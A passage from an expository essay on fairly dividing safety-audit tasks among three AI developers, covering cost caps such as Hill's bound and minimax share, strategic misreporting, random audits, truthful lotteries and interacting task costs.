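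B could copy the trick by reporting 17, 40, 14, 10, 8, 6 and 5. Then none of the three can take more than one rank. If C wins the tie, she takes rank 1 and leaves. A can divide the other six ranks in several ways. If A puts ranks 2, 3 and 7 in one bundle, B chooses the other bundle and ends up with T4, T6 and T7.

| Who misreports | A's tasks | B's tasks | C's tasks | True costs of A, B and C (%) |
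|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | T2, T3 | T5, T6, T7 | T1, T4 | 24, 24, 34 |
| C | T5, T6, T7 | T1, T3 | T2, T4 | 24, 38, 30 |
| B and C | T2, T3, T5 | T4, T6, T7 | T1 | 32, 26, 20 |

In the table, each developer's true cost is always within its honest cap. A, the only developer who is honest throughout, ends up 8 points worse off but is still 8 points below the cap. So the others can pass some work to A, but the cap limits how much.

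### What C has to know

Whether C's lie helps her depends on B's costs. Suppose B found the big experiments easy and the routine work hard, so that her costs for T1 to T7 were 6, 8, 10, 12, 18, 20 and 26. Her sorted list would be the same as before, and so would everyone's ranks. If C were honest, B would take T1, T2 and T3, A would take T5 and T6, and C would get T4 and T7, at a cost of 22%. With the false report, C would again get T2 and T4, at a cost of 30%, so the lie would add 8 points to her cost instead of saving her 4 as it did before.

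*It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao, 2025) calls a false report safe if it never leaves the person who makes it worse off, whatever the others report. C's false report is not safe in this sense. The paper measures how hard a rule is to exploit by the fewest other participants whose reports someone must know to lie both safely and profitably. The number is zero for an auction in which the highest bidder pays her own bid, because a bidder can always bid slightly below her true value. When three people take turns choosing seven goods, knowing one other person's report can be enough.

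Hartman and his co-authors also constructed a rule for goods that always satisfies EF1 and can be safely exploited only by someone who knows all the other reports. But the rule involves an NP-hard calculation, and they studied goods, auctions, cakes, votes and matchings rather than chores. Secrecy may also be weak protection among three AI developers, because they hire from the same pool of specialists and may use the same contractors. C could probably guess B's costs fairly well.

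By lying, C also loses the protection she would have had if she had reported honestly. By her false figures, a bundle of T1, T4, T5 and T7 costs 40, so the organisers could give it to her without breaking their promise. Its true cost to her is 54%. A cautious developer who knows nothing about the others should therefore not lie as C did.

### A cap that rewards a false report

Even such a cautious developer may have a reason to lie, because her report determines her cap as well as her bundle. If B reports honestly, her cap is 49.3%, which permits bundles that cost her up to 48%. If she instead reports costs of 20%, 20%, 18%, 14%, 12%, 9% and 7%, her worst-task share falls from 26% to 20% and her cap falls to 40%.

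The organisers must then give B a bundle that costs no more than 40 by her report. The worst such bundle for her is T1 and T2, which she reported at 20 each but which together truly cost her 46%. The lie has improved her worst case from 48% to 46%, and she didn't need to know anything about the algorithm or the other developers. If A and C are honest, the algorithm gives her the same three tasks whether or not she lies, so the lie does not make her worse off in this instance.

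No other report would do better for B:

1. If she reports a worst-task share of 25% or less, any two tasks fit within her cap. The organisers could therefore give her T1 and T2, which cost 46%.
2. If she reports a larger share, her cap is at least two thirds of what she reports for all the tasks except the largest. Suppose she names T2 as the largest. Sort the others into three pairs: T1 and T6, T3 and T5, and T4 and T7. By her report, at least one pair must make up a third or more of those six tasks, so the other two pairs together fit within her cap. Their true costs are 28%, 28% and 18%, so any two pairs cost at least 46%.
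3. If she names a different task as the largest, the remaining six cost her more in truth, and the same argument gives a worst case above 46%.

Babaioff and Feige call a share self-maximizing if an agent cannot improve her worst case by making a false report instead of an honest one. Her worst case is the bundle she likes least, by her true preferences, among those her report allows. Hill's bound fails this test because B can improve her worst case with a false report. A cannot gain by misreporting her cap, because no guarantee can go below her minimax share of 40%. C cannot get below 40% either.

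Their example uses the proportional share, with goods. Three people divide four items, and one person values the items at 5, 4, 4 and 2. Her proportional share is 5, so the organisers may give her the first item alone. If she reports 4, 4, 4 and 3 instead, no single item reaches 5, so she must receive at least two. Any two items are worth at least 6 to her at her true values.

The minimax share does pass the test. Whatever costs a developer reports, the minimax share computed from them allows every bundle in some three-way split of the tasks. At least one of those bundles truly costs her at least her true minimax share, so no report can give her a better worst case than honesty does. Babaioff and Feige prove that for goods, any fixed fraction of the share fails the test. The organisers therefore shouldn't assume that a cap of 15/13 of the minimax share rewards honesty.

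### Two ways to repair the cap

Babaioff and Feige proved that any share that can be guaranteed can be replaced with one that is also self-maximizing and never worse for anyone. For costs, the organisers find the report that would give each developer the lowest worst-case cost, then make that cost her new cap.

The new caps can all be met together because the organisers could run the original algorithm on those most favorable reports. Each resulting bundle would be allowed under its owner's favorable report, so its true cost would be within her new cap. No developer can lower her new cap by lying, because it is already based on the report that favors her most. In the example, B's cap falls to 46% and the other two stay at 40%.

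With seven tasks, a short argument was enough to find B's best report. In general the organisers would have to search through every report a developer could make, and Babaioff and Feige left open whether a fast method exists for additive costs. A finance department could also no longer compute the cap from just the worst task and the total, as it can with Hill's, and that simplicity is one of the main attractions of Hill's cap.

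Caps based on an order of turns are more practical. The organisers fix the order in which three seats, X, Y and Z, will choose tasks. Each developer then works out the bundles that would result if all three seats had her costs and always took the least costly task left. Her cap is the cost of the most costly bundle. The organisers can always meet these caps by letting the developers take turns in that order, because the others' choices can't be worse for her than the choices of people with her costs.

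Suppose the order is Z, Y, Y, Z, Z, Y, X. On B's list, Z takes tasks of 6, 12 and 18, for a total of 36. Y takes tasks of 8, 10 and 20, for a total of 38, and X takes only the task of 26. B's cap is therefore 38%. The table compares the caps.

| Developer | Hill's bound (%) | Hill's bound after the repair (%) | Cap from this order of turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 49.3 | 46 | 38 |
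| C | 40 | 40 | 42 |

This order happens to suit these three lists. For a developer with six equal tasks and a seventh that costs almost nothing, the cap would be about 50%, compared with Hill's bound of about 42% and a minimax share of 33.3%. The organisers also have to choose the order before they see any reports. If they adjusted it afterwards, the developers' figures would influence it, and honest reporting might no longer give a developer the best worst case.

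Babaioff and Feige note that for chores these caps are self-maximizing and easy to compute. They also note that a suitable order keeps every cap within a factor of 5/3 of the minimax share, and so within 5/3 of any other guarantee. Feige and Huang later gave orders that achieve a factor of 8/5, and computer-assisted analysis suggests that the true factor for these orders is below 1.543. They also proved that no order can do better than 3/2 when the group is large enough.

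The organisers can choose any assignment within the caps, such as the one that cost A, B and C 24%, 24% and 34%. They don't have to let the developers take turns, even though the caps come from an order of turns.

A self-maximizing cap gives a developer a reason to be honest if she wants the best worst case and doesn't know how the organisers will choose among the permitted assignments. If she knows the algorithm and has a good idea of the other reports, she can simulate the result of every report she might make, as C did, and the cap no longer matters to her decision. The organisers could keep their selection method secret until all reports are in, but members might then trust the result less. Making honesty optimal even for a well-informed developer requires a different kind of assignment rule, and Li, Li and Liu list an incentive-compatible version of their result for chores as an open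 problem.

### Checking costs against records

The organisers could also try to verify the figures. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) traces this approach to Townsend's 1979 work on loans, in which a lender pays to check what a borrower has earned, and cites later work on dividing things without payments.

Past invoices would be useful for routine work, because a developer who has bought regular briefings or built testing software before can show what she paid. But A has never run a biology programme, so she has no invoice for anything like T1. Accounts may also record staff time by department instead of by project. And an old invoice may overstate the current cost, since a team that already has the tools could do the task for much less.

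The more serious difficulty is that a developer who exaggerates the cost of a task usually avoids doing it. Suppose the seven tasks would cost C $20 million in total, including $4 million for T3. She could quote the other six honestly but quote $7 million for T3. Her reported total would be $23 million, her worst-task share about 30% and her cap about 46%. Ranks 1 and 2 together would come to about 48%, above her cap, so she could take only one. B would again go first, and C would end up with tasks that truly cost her 30%. She would save $800,000, and every invoice she submitted would match her quote, because she would never do T3.

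*The Anarchy of Scheduling Without Money* (Giannakopoulos, Koutsoupias and Kyropoulou, 2016) studies a rule that would make such a lie riskier. Machines report how long each job would take them, and a machine that gets a job must spend at least the time it reported. Under a similar rule, if C quoted $7 million for T3 and received it, she would have to spend $7 million on it, perhaps by running a more thorough test. That should deter a developer who isn't sure she can avoid the task, but it wouldn't deter C if she were confident that T3 would go to B.

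Checks on finished work are more powerful when payments are involved. *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (2013) cites Nisan and Ronen's finding that an organiser who can verify costs and actions after the work is done has dramatically more power, but in that setting the organiser can adjust payments. Without payments, the organisers would need fines or a heavier workload in the next round.

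Checking quotes before assigning the tasks would help more. The developers may hire contractors, so a task should not cost a developer much more than a competent contractor would charge. The organisers could ask for outside bids on the larger tasks and reject any quote well above the lowest suitable bid. C's lie works only if she quotes more than about $6.7 million for T3, so a firm bid of $6 million would stop it. Nobody would have to look at C's books, but the organisers would need a contractor who is willing to bid and able to do the work, which may be hard to find for the most specialised tests.

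### How often to check

Checking every quote would be expensive, but random checks with a penalty can work. A developer who lies gains some amount if nobody checks, and pays a penalty if someone does. For the lie to be unprofitable on average, the probability of a check must be at least

gain / (gain + penalty)

C's gain is $800,000. If the penalty were also $800,000, the organisers would have to check half the time. A penalty of $3.2 million would reduce this to one time in five, and $7.2 million to one in ten.

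The formula comes from *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (Ertemel, 2026), which studies a related problem in which an authority divides a limited sum among people who may exaggerate their claims. In that model, audits always reveal the truth, and the authority corrects any false claim it finds before dividing the money. An audit of a cost estimate would be less certain. If the auditor caught only half the lies she checked, she would have to check twice as often. For lies where that would require a checking rate above 100%, the penalty would have to be larger.

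Ertemel also found that the division rule affects how much checking is needed, because some rules reward exaggeration more than others. In this model, the rule that needs the fewest audits gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody receives more than she claimed. No comparable result is known for Hill's bound, but there too, whatever reduces the gain from a lie also reduces the number of checks needed.

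It can matter whether the organisers check developers separately or together. In one of Ertemel's examples, two people each have a true claim of 1 and could falsely claim 3, the sum to divide is 4 and the penalty is 1. If both lie and the authority checks each of them independently half the time, a liar gets 1.25 on average, compared with 1 for honesty, because she receives 3 when the authority catches only her rival. If the authority instead checks both or neither, with equal probability, a liar averages 1, the same as for honesty. Lies interact in the developers' example too, since C's true cost fell from 30% to 20% when B also began to lie. The organisers should therefore consider checking either all the developers in a round or none of them.

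They could also focus on the figures that matter most. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), the auditor sets a separate probability of checking each possible report. A similar policy here would mean checking a developer's largest quote more often than her smallest, because the largest quote affects both her cap and the number of ranks she can take.

If the regime runs for many years, the threat of worse treatment in future rounds might replace fines. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, study an organiser who gives out one desirable item per round, without monetary transfers, and can pay to check how much the winner really valued it. Under their method, this threat keeps participants close to honest, and the number of checks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The paper extends the result to audits that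 are noisy or that participants can partly distort.

This method doesn't transfer easily to audit tasks. Checking winners works for desirable items because someone who exaggerates an item's value tends to win it. But a developer who exaggerates a task's cost tends to avoid the task, so the organisers would have to check the developers who did not get it. The result also concerns many rounds, and a group that divides its tasks once a year would have only ten in a decade.

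A small lie is harder to catch than C's. Suppose all seven tasks would cost B $5 million. Her false report puts T2 at $1 million instead of $1.3 million and raises four of the smaller tasks by $50,000 to $100,000 each. Honest estimates for new work could easily be off by that much, so an auditor would struggle to show that B had lied. The lie improves her worst case by only $100,000, which might be less than the cost of the audit. A self-maximizing cap would deal with B better because it removes her reason to lie about the cap, and nobody has to prove what T2 would have cost her.

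## Assignment rules under which honest reporting is best

Under a truthful rule, no developer can lower its cost by lying, whatever the others report. A self-maximizing cap doesn't stop a well-informed developer like C from lying.

A rule that ignores the developers' reports is truthful, because nobody has a reason to lie. For example, the organisers could announce that B will do T1 and A will do everything else. But A would then bear 60%, and a developer in A's place who found T1 trivial would bear nearly 100%. The organisers need to know the lowest cap a truthful rule can guarantee when no money changes hands.

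### Two developers

There is an exact answer for two developers if the rule leaves nothing to chance. Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?*, proved that with m tasks, the lowest cap such a rule can always keep to is

(2 − 1/⌊m/2⌋) × the minimax share

Here ⌊m/2⌋ is half the number of tasks, rounded down. The factor is 1 for two or three tasks, 1.5 for four or five and 1.67 for six or seven, and it approaches 2 as the number of tasks grows. With two developers, each one's minimax share is at least half of her total, so a cap of twice that share would let the organisers assign her every task.

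Li, Moulin and colleagues showed that Hill's bound for two developers is never more than 4/3 of the minimax share. A rule that always met Hill's bound would therefore keep both developers within 4/3 of their minimax shares. With four or more tasks, no deterministic truthful rule can do that, so none can always meet Hill's bound. Neither paper draws this conclusion, but it follows from their two results.

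The proof of the first result starts from rules for sharing desirable items. Suppose the organisers have a rule for two people under which each gets the most value by reporting honestly. They apply it to the developers' reported costs as if these were values, then swap the two bundles. Each developer's cost is then her total cost for all the tasks minus the cost of the bundle the rule first gave her. Honest reporting maximises the cost of that first bundle, so it minimises the cost of the tasks she ends up with.

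Amanatidis and three co-authors classified all the truthful rules for dividing desirable items between two people in 2017, and the swap turns their classification into one for tasks. Every such rule is a picking-exchange rule, which can have two parts. In the picking part, a developer chooses the bundle that costs her least from a fixed menu drawn from some group of tasks, and the other developer does the rest of that group. In the exchange part, each developer starts with certain tasks, and fixed swaps go ahead only if both developers gain. A developer's report determines which options she accepts, but it can't change the options themselves.

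Fixed menus can leave a developer with a cost above Hill's bound. Suppose the organisers put four tasks into two pairs, and each developer picks one task from her own pair and also does whatever the other developer leaves. If one developer's costs are 25% and 25% in her own pair and 50% and 0% in the other, she may end up with 25% + 50% = 75%, while Hill's bound for her is 50%.

A very lopsided rule achieves the best possible guarantee. One developer names her worst task, the other does it, and the first does all the rest. In her most even split, one bundle has at most ⌊m/2⌋ tasks, so her worst task is at least 1/⌊m/2⌋ as heavy as the lighter bundle. Since neither bundle is heavier than her minimax share, giving that task away leaves her with at most 2 − 1/⌊m/2⌋ times that share. If A and B divided the seven tasks this way and B did the naming, B would hand over T2 and bear the other 74%,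 which is more than her Hill's bound of 55.6% in a group of two.

Switching to the envy test, EF1, doesn't help much. Li, Tao and colleagues show that, for two developers, a truthful rule that always passes EF1 exists for up to four tasks but not for more.

### One turn each

The classification covers only two developers, so larger groups need other methods. If developers take turns picking tasks, one can sometimes gain by picking dishonestly. Aziz, Li and Wu (2020), in *Approximate and Strategyproof Maximin Share Allocation of Chores with Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with two developers and four tasks, P, Q, R and S. The first developer prefers them in that order, while the second likes S best, then Q, P and R. If both pick honestly, the first takes P, the second S and the first Q, which leaves the second with R, her worst task. If the second takes Q on her first turn instead, the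 first takes R, and the second ends up with both Q and S.

This trick fails if each developer has only one turn and takes all her tasks at once. The organisers fix the order and the number of tasks for each turn in advance, so she can do no better than take the least burdensome tasks left. Suppose B goes first and takes four tasks, A goes second and takes two, and C takes the last one. B then takes T4 to T7, with a burden of 36%, A takes T2 and T3 (24%), and C takes T1 (20%). These burdens add up to 80, slightly less than the 82 from the algorithm for Hill's bound.

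That order suits these costs, but the organisers have to choose it before they see any reports. If C went first, she would take T4 to T7, which make up 44% of her total cost, above her Hill's bound of 40%. A developer who finds all seven tasks equally costly would bear 57% if she went first, above her Hill's bound of 42.9%.

Long task lists make the problem worse. The last developer has no choice, so the others should leave her only a few tasks. An earlier developer can safely take more, in proportion to how many she leaves, because each task she leaves is at least as burdensome to her as any she takes. If each developer takes up to K times the number she leaves divided by the size of the group, the total the group can handle grows by a factor of about eᴷ over all the turns. So K must grow with the logarithm of the number of tasks per developer. Aziz, Li and Wu prove that the best one-turn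 rule's guarantee, as a multiple of the minimax share, is of this order.

Truthful rules can guarantee more if the organisers already know how each developer ranks the tasks, and only the sizes of the costs are private. For this case, Aziz, Li and Wu (2019), in *Strategyproof and Approximately Maxmin Fair Share Allocation of Chores*, found rules that keep everyone within twice the minimax share, or 1.5 times for up to three developers. The orders of turns that Feige and Huang found later, which keep everyone within 1.6 times the minimax share, would work here too, because the organisers could take the developers' turns for them without any reports. But AI companies' rankings may be hard to know. An outsider might guess that everyone finds T1 harder than T7, but not that B would rather do T1 than T2.

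### A lottery that ignores the size of the reports

Organisers can do better if they are willing to assign tasks by lottery. A lottery is truthful in expectation if no false report can lower a developer's expected cost. Ma, Tao and Wang (2026) point out in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* that a false report may still help her in a particular draw.

The simplest such lottery draws a developer separately for each task. Each developer expects to bear a third of her total, whatever anyone reports. But about once in 729 draws, a single developer would get all seven tasks. Aziz, Li and Wu reduced this risk by letting developers hand back their most costly tasks once for the organisers to reassign. Their guarantee still holds only on average, but budgeting requires one that holds in every draw.

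Lin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful-in-Expectation MMS Allocations for Chores*, found a lottery with such a guarantee in September 2026. It works as follows for n developers:

1. The organisers add imaginary tasks that cost nothing until the number of tasks is a multiple of n.
2. They sort each developer's tasks from most to least costly and cut her list into blocks of n.
3. They prepare n complete assignments. Each one gives every developer exactly one task from each of her blocks, and across all n assignments each developer gets each task exactly once.
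4. They draw one of the n assignments at random.

The third step is always possible. Every block holds n tasks, and every task is in n blocks, one for each developer. A theorem that Philip Hall proved in 1935 therefore guarantees that the organisers can match every task with a different block, which gives the first assignment. Once they remove those matches, every task has n − 1 possible blocks left and every block has n − 1 tasks left, so the theorem applies again. Repeating this gives the remaining assignments.

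With seven tasks and three developers, the organisers add two imaginary tasks. All three developers happen to have the same blocks: T1 to T3, T4 to T6, and T7 with the imaginary tasks. One possible set of assignments is:

| Draw | A | B | C | Costs to A, B and C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1, T5 | T2, T6, T7 | T3, T4 | 48, 40, 34 |
| 2 | T2, T6, T7 | T3, T4 | T1, T5 | 28, 30, 32 |
| 3 | T3, T4 | T1, T5 | T2, T6, T7 | 24, 30, 34 |

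Whatever anyone reports, each developer does each task in exactly one of the three draws, so she has a one in three chance of getting it. Her three costs add up to 100, so she bears 33.3% of the total on average. A false report could change which tasks she gets together, but not this average. Before the draw, nobody has a reason to envy anyone else, because all three have the same chance of every task.

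A developer who cares only about her average cost is therefore equally well off whether she lies or reports honestly. But the blocks also limit her cost in every draw, which gives her a reason to be honest. The worst bundle they allow her contains the most costly task of each block. Whatever she reports, any two blocks hold six tasks, so at least one of her seven worst tasks must lie in the third. The same reasoning applies to every other block, so no false report can give her a better worst case than an honest one does. In the previous section's terms, the limit is self-maximizing.

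### What the lottery promises in terms of the worst task

Lin, Tao and colleagues state their guarantee as a multiple of the minimax share: 2 − 1/n, or 1.67 for three developers. They do not mention Hill's bound. But an inequality in their proof also gives a cap based on the worst-task share α:

cap = α + (1 − α)/n

A developer's share of her first block costs her at most α. The worst task in her second block and the n − 1 tasks ranked just above it form a group of n. That task costs no more than any other in the group, so it costs at most an nth of the group's total. The same is true of every later block. These groups don't overlap, and none includes her worst task overall, so together they cost at most 1 − α. Everything she gets after the first block therefore costs at most (1 − α)/n.

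The cap is 60% for A, 50.7% for B and 46.7% for C, the same as the limits implied by EF1. A's cap is 20 points above her Hill's bound of 40%. This difference would affect her, because any draw that gives her T1 also gives her one of T4, T5 and T6, and she would then bear at least 48%.

### Naming the worst tasks

A would be better off if a developer who gets a very large task could be excused from the rest. Lin, Tao and colleagues achieve this with a second lottery, in which each developer first names her k worst tasks. The organisers then draw n − k developers at random. They exempt each drawn developer from the tasks she named, sort the rest of her list into blocks of n − k, and give her one task from each block. The other k developers each do one of the k remaining tasks.

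With three developers and k = 1, two developers do three tasks each and the third does one. A developer's chance of doing a task starts at 1/3, falls by 1/3 if she names the task, and rises by 1/6 for each other developer who names it. She controls only the reduction for the task she names, so she minimizes her expected cost by naming the task that costs her most.

In the example, A and C name T1 (C breaks her tie with T3 by task number). Only B names T2, so she never has to do it. The expected costs are 28.7% for A, 31.3% for B and 32.7% for C, all lower than under the simple lottery.

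This lottery guarantees 2 − 1/(n − k) times the minimax share, as long as k is less than half of n. The guarantee is 1.5 times the share for three developers and 1.75 times for six. Two developers need a separate version. If they name different tasks, each does the one the other named, and a coin toss decides who gets which half of the rest. If they name the same task, a coin toss assigns them two bundles that both consider reasonably even. This version guarantees 4/3 of the minimax share. When the task list is long, that is much better than any truthful rule can guarantee without randomness.

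For large groups, the factor from naming tasks approaches 2 again. Lin, Tao and colleagues keep it below 1.97 by pairing the developers whose lists are hardest to handle. In half of the draws, one member of the pair has twice the usual chance of getting the large tasks and half the usual chance of getting the small ones. The other has no chance of getting the large tasks and a higher than usual chance of getting the small ones. In the other half, the two swap chances, so each still has the usual chance of getting every task overall. This method needs at least 19 developers, so six companies could not use it.

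The worst-task share also gives a cap for the naming lottery. Suppose one of three developers has a worst task with share α and a second-worst task with share β. If she has to do three tasks, the first has a share of at most β. By the same argument as before, the other two together have at most half of the remaining 1 − α − β. The total is at most (1 − α + β)/2, which can't exceed 50% because β is at most α. If she does a single task, its share is at most α. Her cap is therefore 50% or α, whichever is larger.

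For any of the three developers whose worst task makes up at least 25% of her total, this equals the monotone version of Hill's bound. It equals Hill's exact bound once that task makes up half of her total.

For six developers who name two tasks each, the same calculation gives a cap of (1 + α)/4 when α is at most 1/3, and a cap of α when α is larger.

| α (%) | Hill's bound (%) | Simple lottery (%) | Lottery with two named tasks (%) |
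|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.5 | 25 | 27.5 |
| 15 | 28.3 | 29.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 30 |
| 25 | 25 | 37.5 | 31.3 |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 40 |

So requiring truthfulness does not loosen the cap for a company whose list is dominated by one huge task, such as a large human trial. It can loosen the cap most for companies whose worst task is around a quarter of their total.

### Can a truthful rule meet Hill's bound?

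Li, Moulin and colleagues left open whether a truthful rule can meet Hill's bound, or at least come close to it. The lotteries do come close. Hill's bound is never below the minimax share, so a lottery that stays within 1.5 times the minimax share also stays within 1.5 times Hill's bound.

The exact version still appears to be open, except for two developers and rules that don't use chance. With three developers, one kind of lottery cannot achieve it. Lin, Tao and colleagues prove a limit on lotteries that give everyone an equal chance of every task, using the following costs, shown as percentages.

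| Developer | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Hill's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Second and third | 16.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 44.4 |

If the first developer does task 1, she can't do anything else without exceeding her bound. One of the others must then do two of the remaining tasks, which cost that developer at least 50% and exceed her bound. So no assignment within all three bounds gives task 1 to the first developer, but a lottery with equal chances must give it to her a third of the time.

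Lotteries with unequal chances might still meet Hill's bound. Lin, Tao and colleagues prove that no lottery that is truthful in expectation can guarantee less than 4/3 of the minimax share for two developers, 8/7 for three or 13/12 for larger groups. These limits don't rule out meeting Hill's bound, which can be equally far above the minimax share for two developers and further above it for three or more.

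In the example behind the 13/12, all developers have the same costs, which add up to slightly more than 11 per developer. If the cap were below 13/12, a developer could exaggerate certain costs so that every permitted bundle truly cost her at most 11. For honesty to be at least as good on average, each developer's expected cost would have to be at most 11 when everyone is honest. That is impossible, because all the tasks must be assigned and their total cost is more than 11 per developer.

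### The price of truthfulness

The simple lottery ignores who can do a task cheaply. Each developer bears, on average, a third of her total, so the three average burdens always add up to 100 points. The lowest possible total is 78, and the algorithm for Hill's bound reaches 82. The difference can be larger in dollars. If the totals are $20 million each for A and C and $5 million for B, as before, the lottery costs $15 million on average, compared with $8.7 million for the cheapest assignment within Hill's caps.

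Naming tasks recovers some of this loss, because developers tend to avoid what they are worst at. The expected total falls to 92.7 points, or about $13.8 million. But each developer can name only a few tasks. Suppose two developers share four tasks. The tasks cost one developer 49%, 49%, 1% and 1%, and the other 1%, 1%, 49% and 49%. The best assignment totals 4 points, but if each developer names one task, the expected total is 52.

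Li, Tao and colleagues prove a more general result for two developers and tasks that can be divided in any proportion. If a truthful rule's outcome changes smoothly with the reports, the total cost can be arbitrarily many times the lowest possible. For desirable items, a truthful rule can always secure at least half of the highest possible total value. To a developer who cares only about averages, a 30% chance of a task is the same as 30% of the task, so the result for tasks also applies to lotteries whose chances change smoothly. It does not cover the naming lottery, whose chances jump when a developer's ranking changes, but the four-task example suggests that jumps don't solve the problem.

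The developers could trade after the draw. In the first draw in the table, A could swap T1 for B's T2, which would cut A's burden from 48% to 20% and B's from 40% to 34%. But if the organisers made such swaps themselves, based on the reports, the reports would again affect expected burdens, and honest reporting might no longer be best. Developers who expect to bargain later may also have reasons to misreport.

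Some companies may refuse to accept a lottery. If doing the whole list would cost A $20 million, A expects to pay $6.7 million under the simple lottery but has a one-in-three chance of paying $9.6 million. A board could reasonably object to that risk even if it accepts that the lottery is fair. If the same tasks came up every year at the same cost, the organisers could rotate through the three assignments instead of drawing one. Each developer would then do every task once in three years, and no report could change a developer's total cost. But A would still have to build a biology programme for a single year's work.

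For these seven tasks, using the naming lottery to secure honest reports does not reduce the total work. When C alone lied to the algorithm for Hill's bound, the total rose from 82 to 92 points, about the same as the lottery's average when everyone is honest. But under the lottery, C's lie no longer adds to B's workload. That matters most in a group whose members distrust one another and can't check each other's quotes. If outside bids can expose the larger lies, the organisers would do better to keep the ordinary algorithm and Hill's bound.

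## When tasks interact, are barred to some, or arrive over time

A cap can fail even when developers report honestly, if the cost table leaves something out. Hill's bound assumes a fixed list of tasks, open to every developer, with known costs that can be summed across tasks. Audit work can violate each of these assumptions, and some violations are much more serious than others.

### Tests that share a laboratory

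Suppose three developers have identical costs for two biological tests and four small tasks. Each biological test costs $3 million on its own, including $2 million for a secure laboratory. A developer who does both needs only one laboratory, so the pair costs $4 million instead of $6 million. Each small task costs $1 million. The organisers could put these figures into the formula in three ways.

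| Method | Total | α | Hill's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every task separately | $10 million | 30% | $4.67 million |
| Count every task separately, but subtract the saving from the total | $8 million | 37.5% | $3.33 million |
| Treat the two biological tests as one task | $8 million | 50% | $4 million |

No assignment can meet the second method's cap, although that method looks the most accurate. If one developer does both biological tests, that developer bears $4 million. If two developers do one each, either the third does all four small tasks or one of those two also does a small task, and both cases cost somebody at least $4 million.

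The first method gives a safe but loose upper bound on cost. No bundle costs more than the sum of its separate quotes, so a developer whose quotes add up to at most $4.67 million pays no more than that. This holds for any savings from bundling, provided the agreement states the cap in dollars. The cap is 58% of what the whole list would actually cost her.

Bundling, the third method, raises α from 30% to 50% but lowers the cap by $670,000. It helps here because the saving is large. If the pair cost $5 million, the bundle alone would raise the cap to $5 million, and separate quotes would be better.

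Bundling also affects developers who save nothing. In the running example, suppose B's team could do T2 and T3 together for 30 points instead of 44, and the organisers merged the two tasks. B's cap would fall from 49.3 to 37.3 points of her original total, and A's would stay at 40. C would save nothing, but her worst task would rise from 20% to 36%, and her cap from 40% to 42.7%.

### When each developer saves on different groups of tests

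Li, Li and Liu's proof that everyone can meet her exact Hill's bound covers only additive costs. When combining tasks can lower their total cost, even the minimax share can be unattainable. Li, Wang and Zhou (2022), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Chores*, studied submodular costs, where a task never adds more cost to a large set than to a smaller set within it. They constructed cases in which every assignment makes somebody bear n times her minimax share.

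With three developers, their construction has 27 tests arranged in a cube, three along each edge. For each developer, the cube divides into three layers of nine tests, and the layers run in a different direction for each. A developer can do all the tests in one of her layers in one laboratory, and her cost is the number of laboratories she opens. Each developer's minimax share is therefore one laboratory, because she could divide the tests into three bundles of one layer each.

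Suppose nobody opens all three of her laboratories. Each developer then has a layer from which she took no tests. These three layers run in different directions, so they meet in exactly one test, which nobody has taken. Every complete assignment therefore makes somebody open all three laboratories and bear 100% of her total. A single test needs one of the three laboratories, so α is 33.3%, and the formula would give a cap of 44.4%. Separate quotes don't help either, because they would add up to 27 laboratories and allow a developer nine, though she can never need more than three.

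Li, Wang and Zhou also found a limit that always holds when costs are subadditive, meaning that two sets of tasks together never cost more than the sum of their separate costs. For m tasks, some assignment keeps each developer's cost within k times its minimax share, where k is log₂ m rounded up to a whole number. To find it, each developer in turn splits the original list into bundles as evenly as it can, picks the k bundles with the most tasks still available, and takes those tasks. For six companies, k is 3 with seven tasks and 6 with 40 tasks, and a factor of 6 allows one company to do everything.

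Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) say in *MMS Allocation for Chores with Online Agent Arrivals* that this was still the best known result of its kind in September 2026. They matched it to within a constant factor when group members join one by one and each must receive tasks before the next member's costs are known.

More specific kinds of savings are easier to handle. A developer who hires a laboratory by the week pays for whole weeks, even if her tests don't fill them. Li, Wang and Zhou proved that tasks with this kind of pricing can always be divided so that no developer bears more than twice her minimax share, and that for some lists of tasks no smaller factor is possible. A factor of two is also enough when each developer has several teams and her workload is measured by the time until the last team finishes.

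The cube is an artificial example, and companies' savings probably overlap much more than this. Most would save by combining the same biological tests, because those tests need the same containment. Bundling works well in that case, but badly if one company saves by combining T1 with T4 and another by combining T1 with T6.

### Tests that compete for the same experts

Two tests can also cost more together than separately. Suppose four tests all need the same few specialists. Any of three developers could do one test for $2 million, but would have to hire contractors for each additional test, at $3 million per test. One of the three must do at least two tests and pay at least $5 million. The cap is $4 million if calculated from the separate costs, and $4.5 million if calculated from the $11 million that one developer would pay to do all four tests, so both caps are too low.

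Li, Wang and Zhou show that no fixed multiple of the minimax share is always enough if there are no limits on how costs can interact.

The organisers can still get a safe cap by asking each developer to quote what a test would cost when her specialists are busy. Four quotes of $3 million give a total of $12 million and a cap of $6 million. A bundle can't cost more than the sum of these quotes, so the cap holds. Here α stays at 25% because all four quotes rise equally. α would rise if a developer's worst task were one of the few that needed a higher quote.

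If a joint quote differs from the sum of the separate quotes, that suggests the tasks interact. Seven tasks form only 21 pairs, and the organisers need joint quotes only for pairs that use the same laboratory, staff or software. If three or more tasks depend on the same specialists, the organisers should also ask for a joint quote for the whole group.

### Tasks a developer may not do

Suppose C lacks clearance for the materials in T1 and has a conflict of interest in T3. She might try to avoid both by entering a prohibitive cost for each, such as 49%, which leaves 2% for the other five tasks together. Her α and her cap would then both be 49%, so the organisers could give her T1 without breaking their promise.

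A larger figure wouldn't protect her, because every developer's cap allows any single task on the list. The false figures also weaken her protection against the tasks she may do. They make T2 and T4 to T7 look like almost no burden, so the organisers could give her all five, even though they actually make up 60% of her original total.

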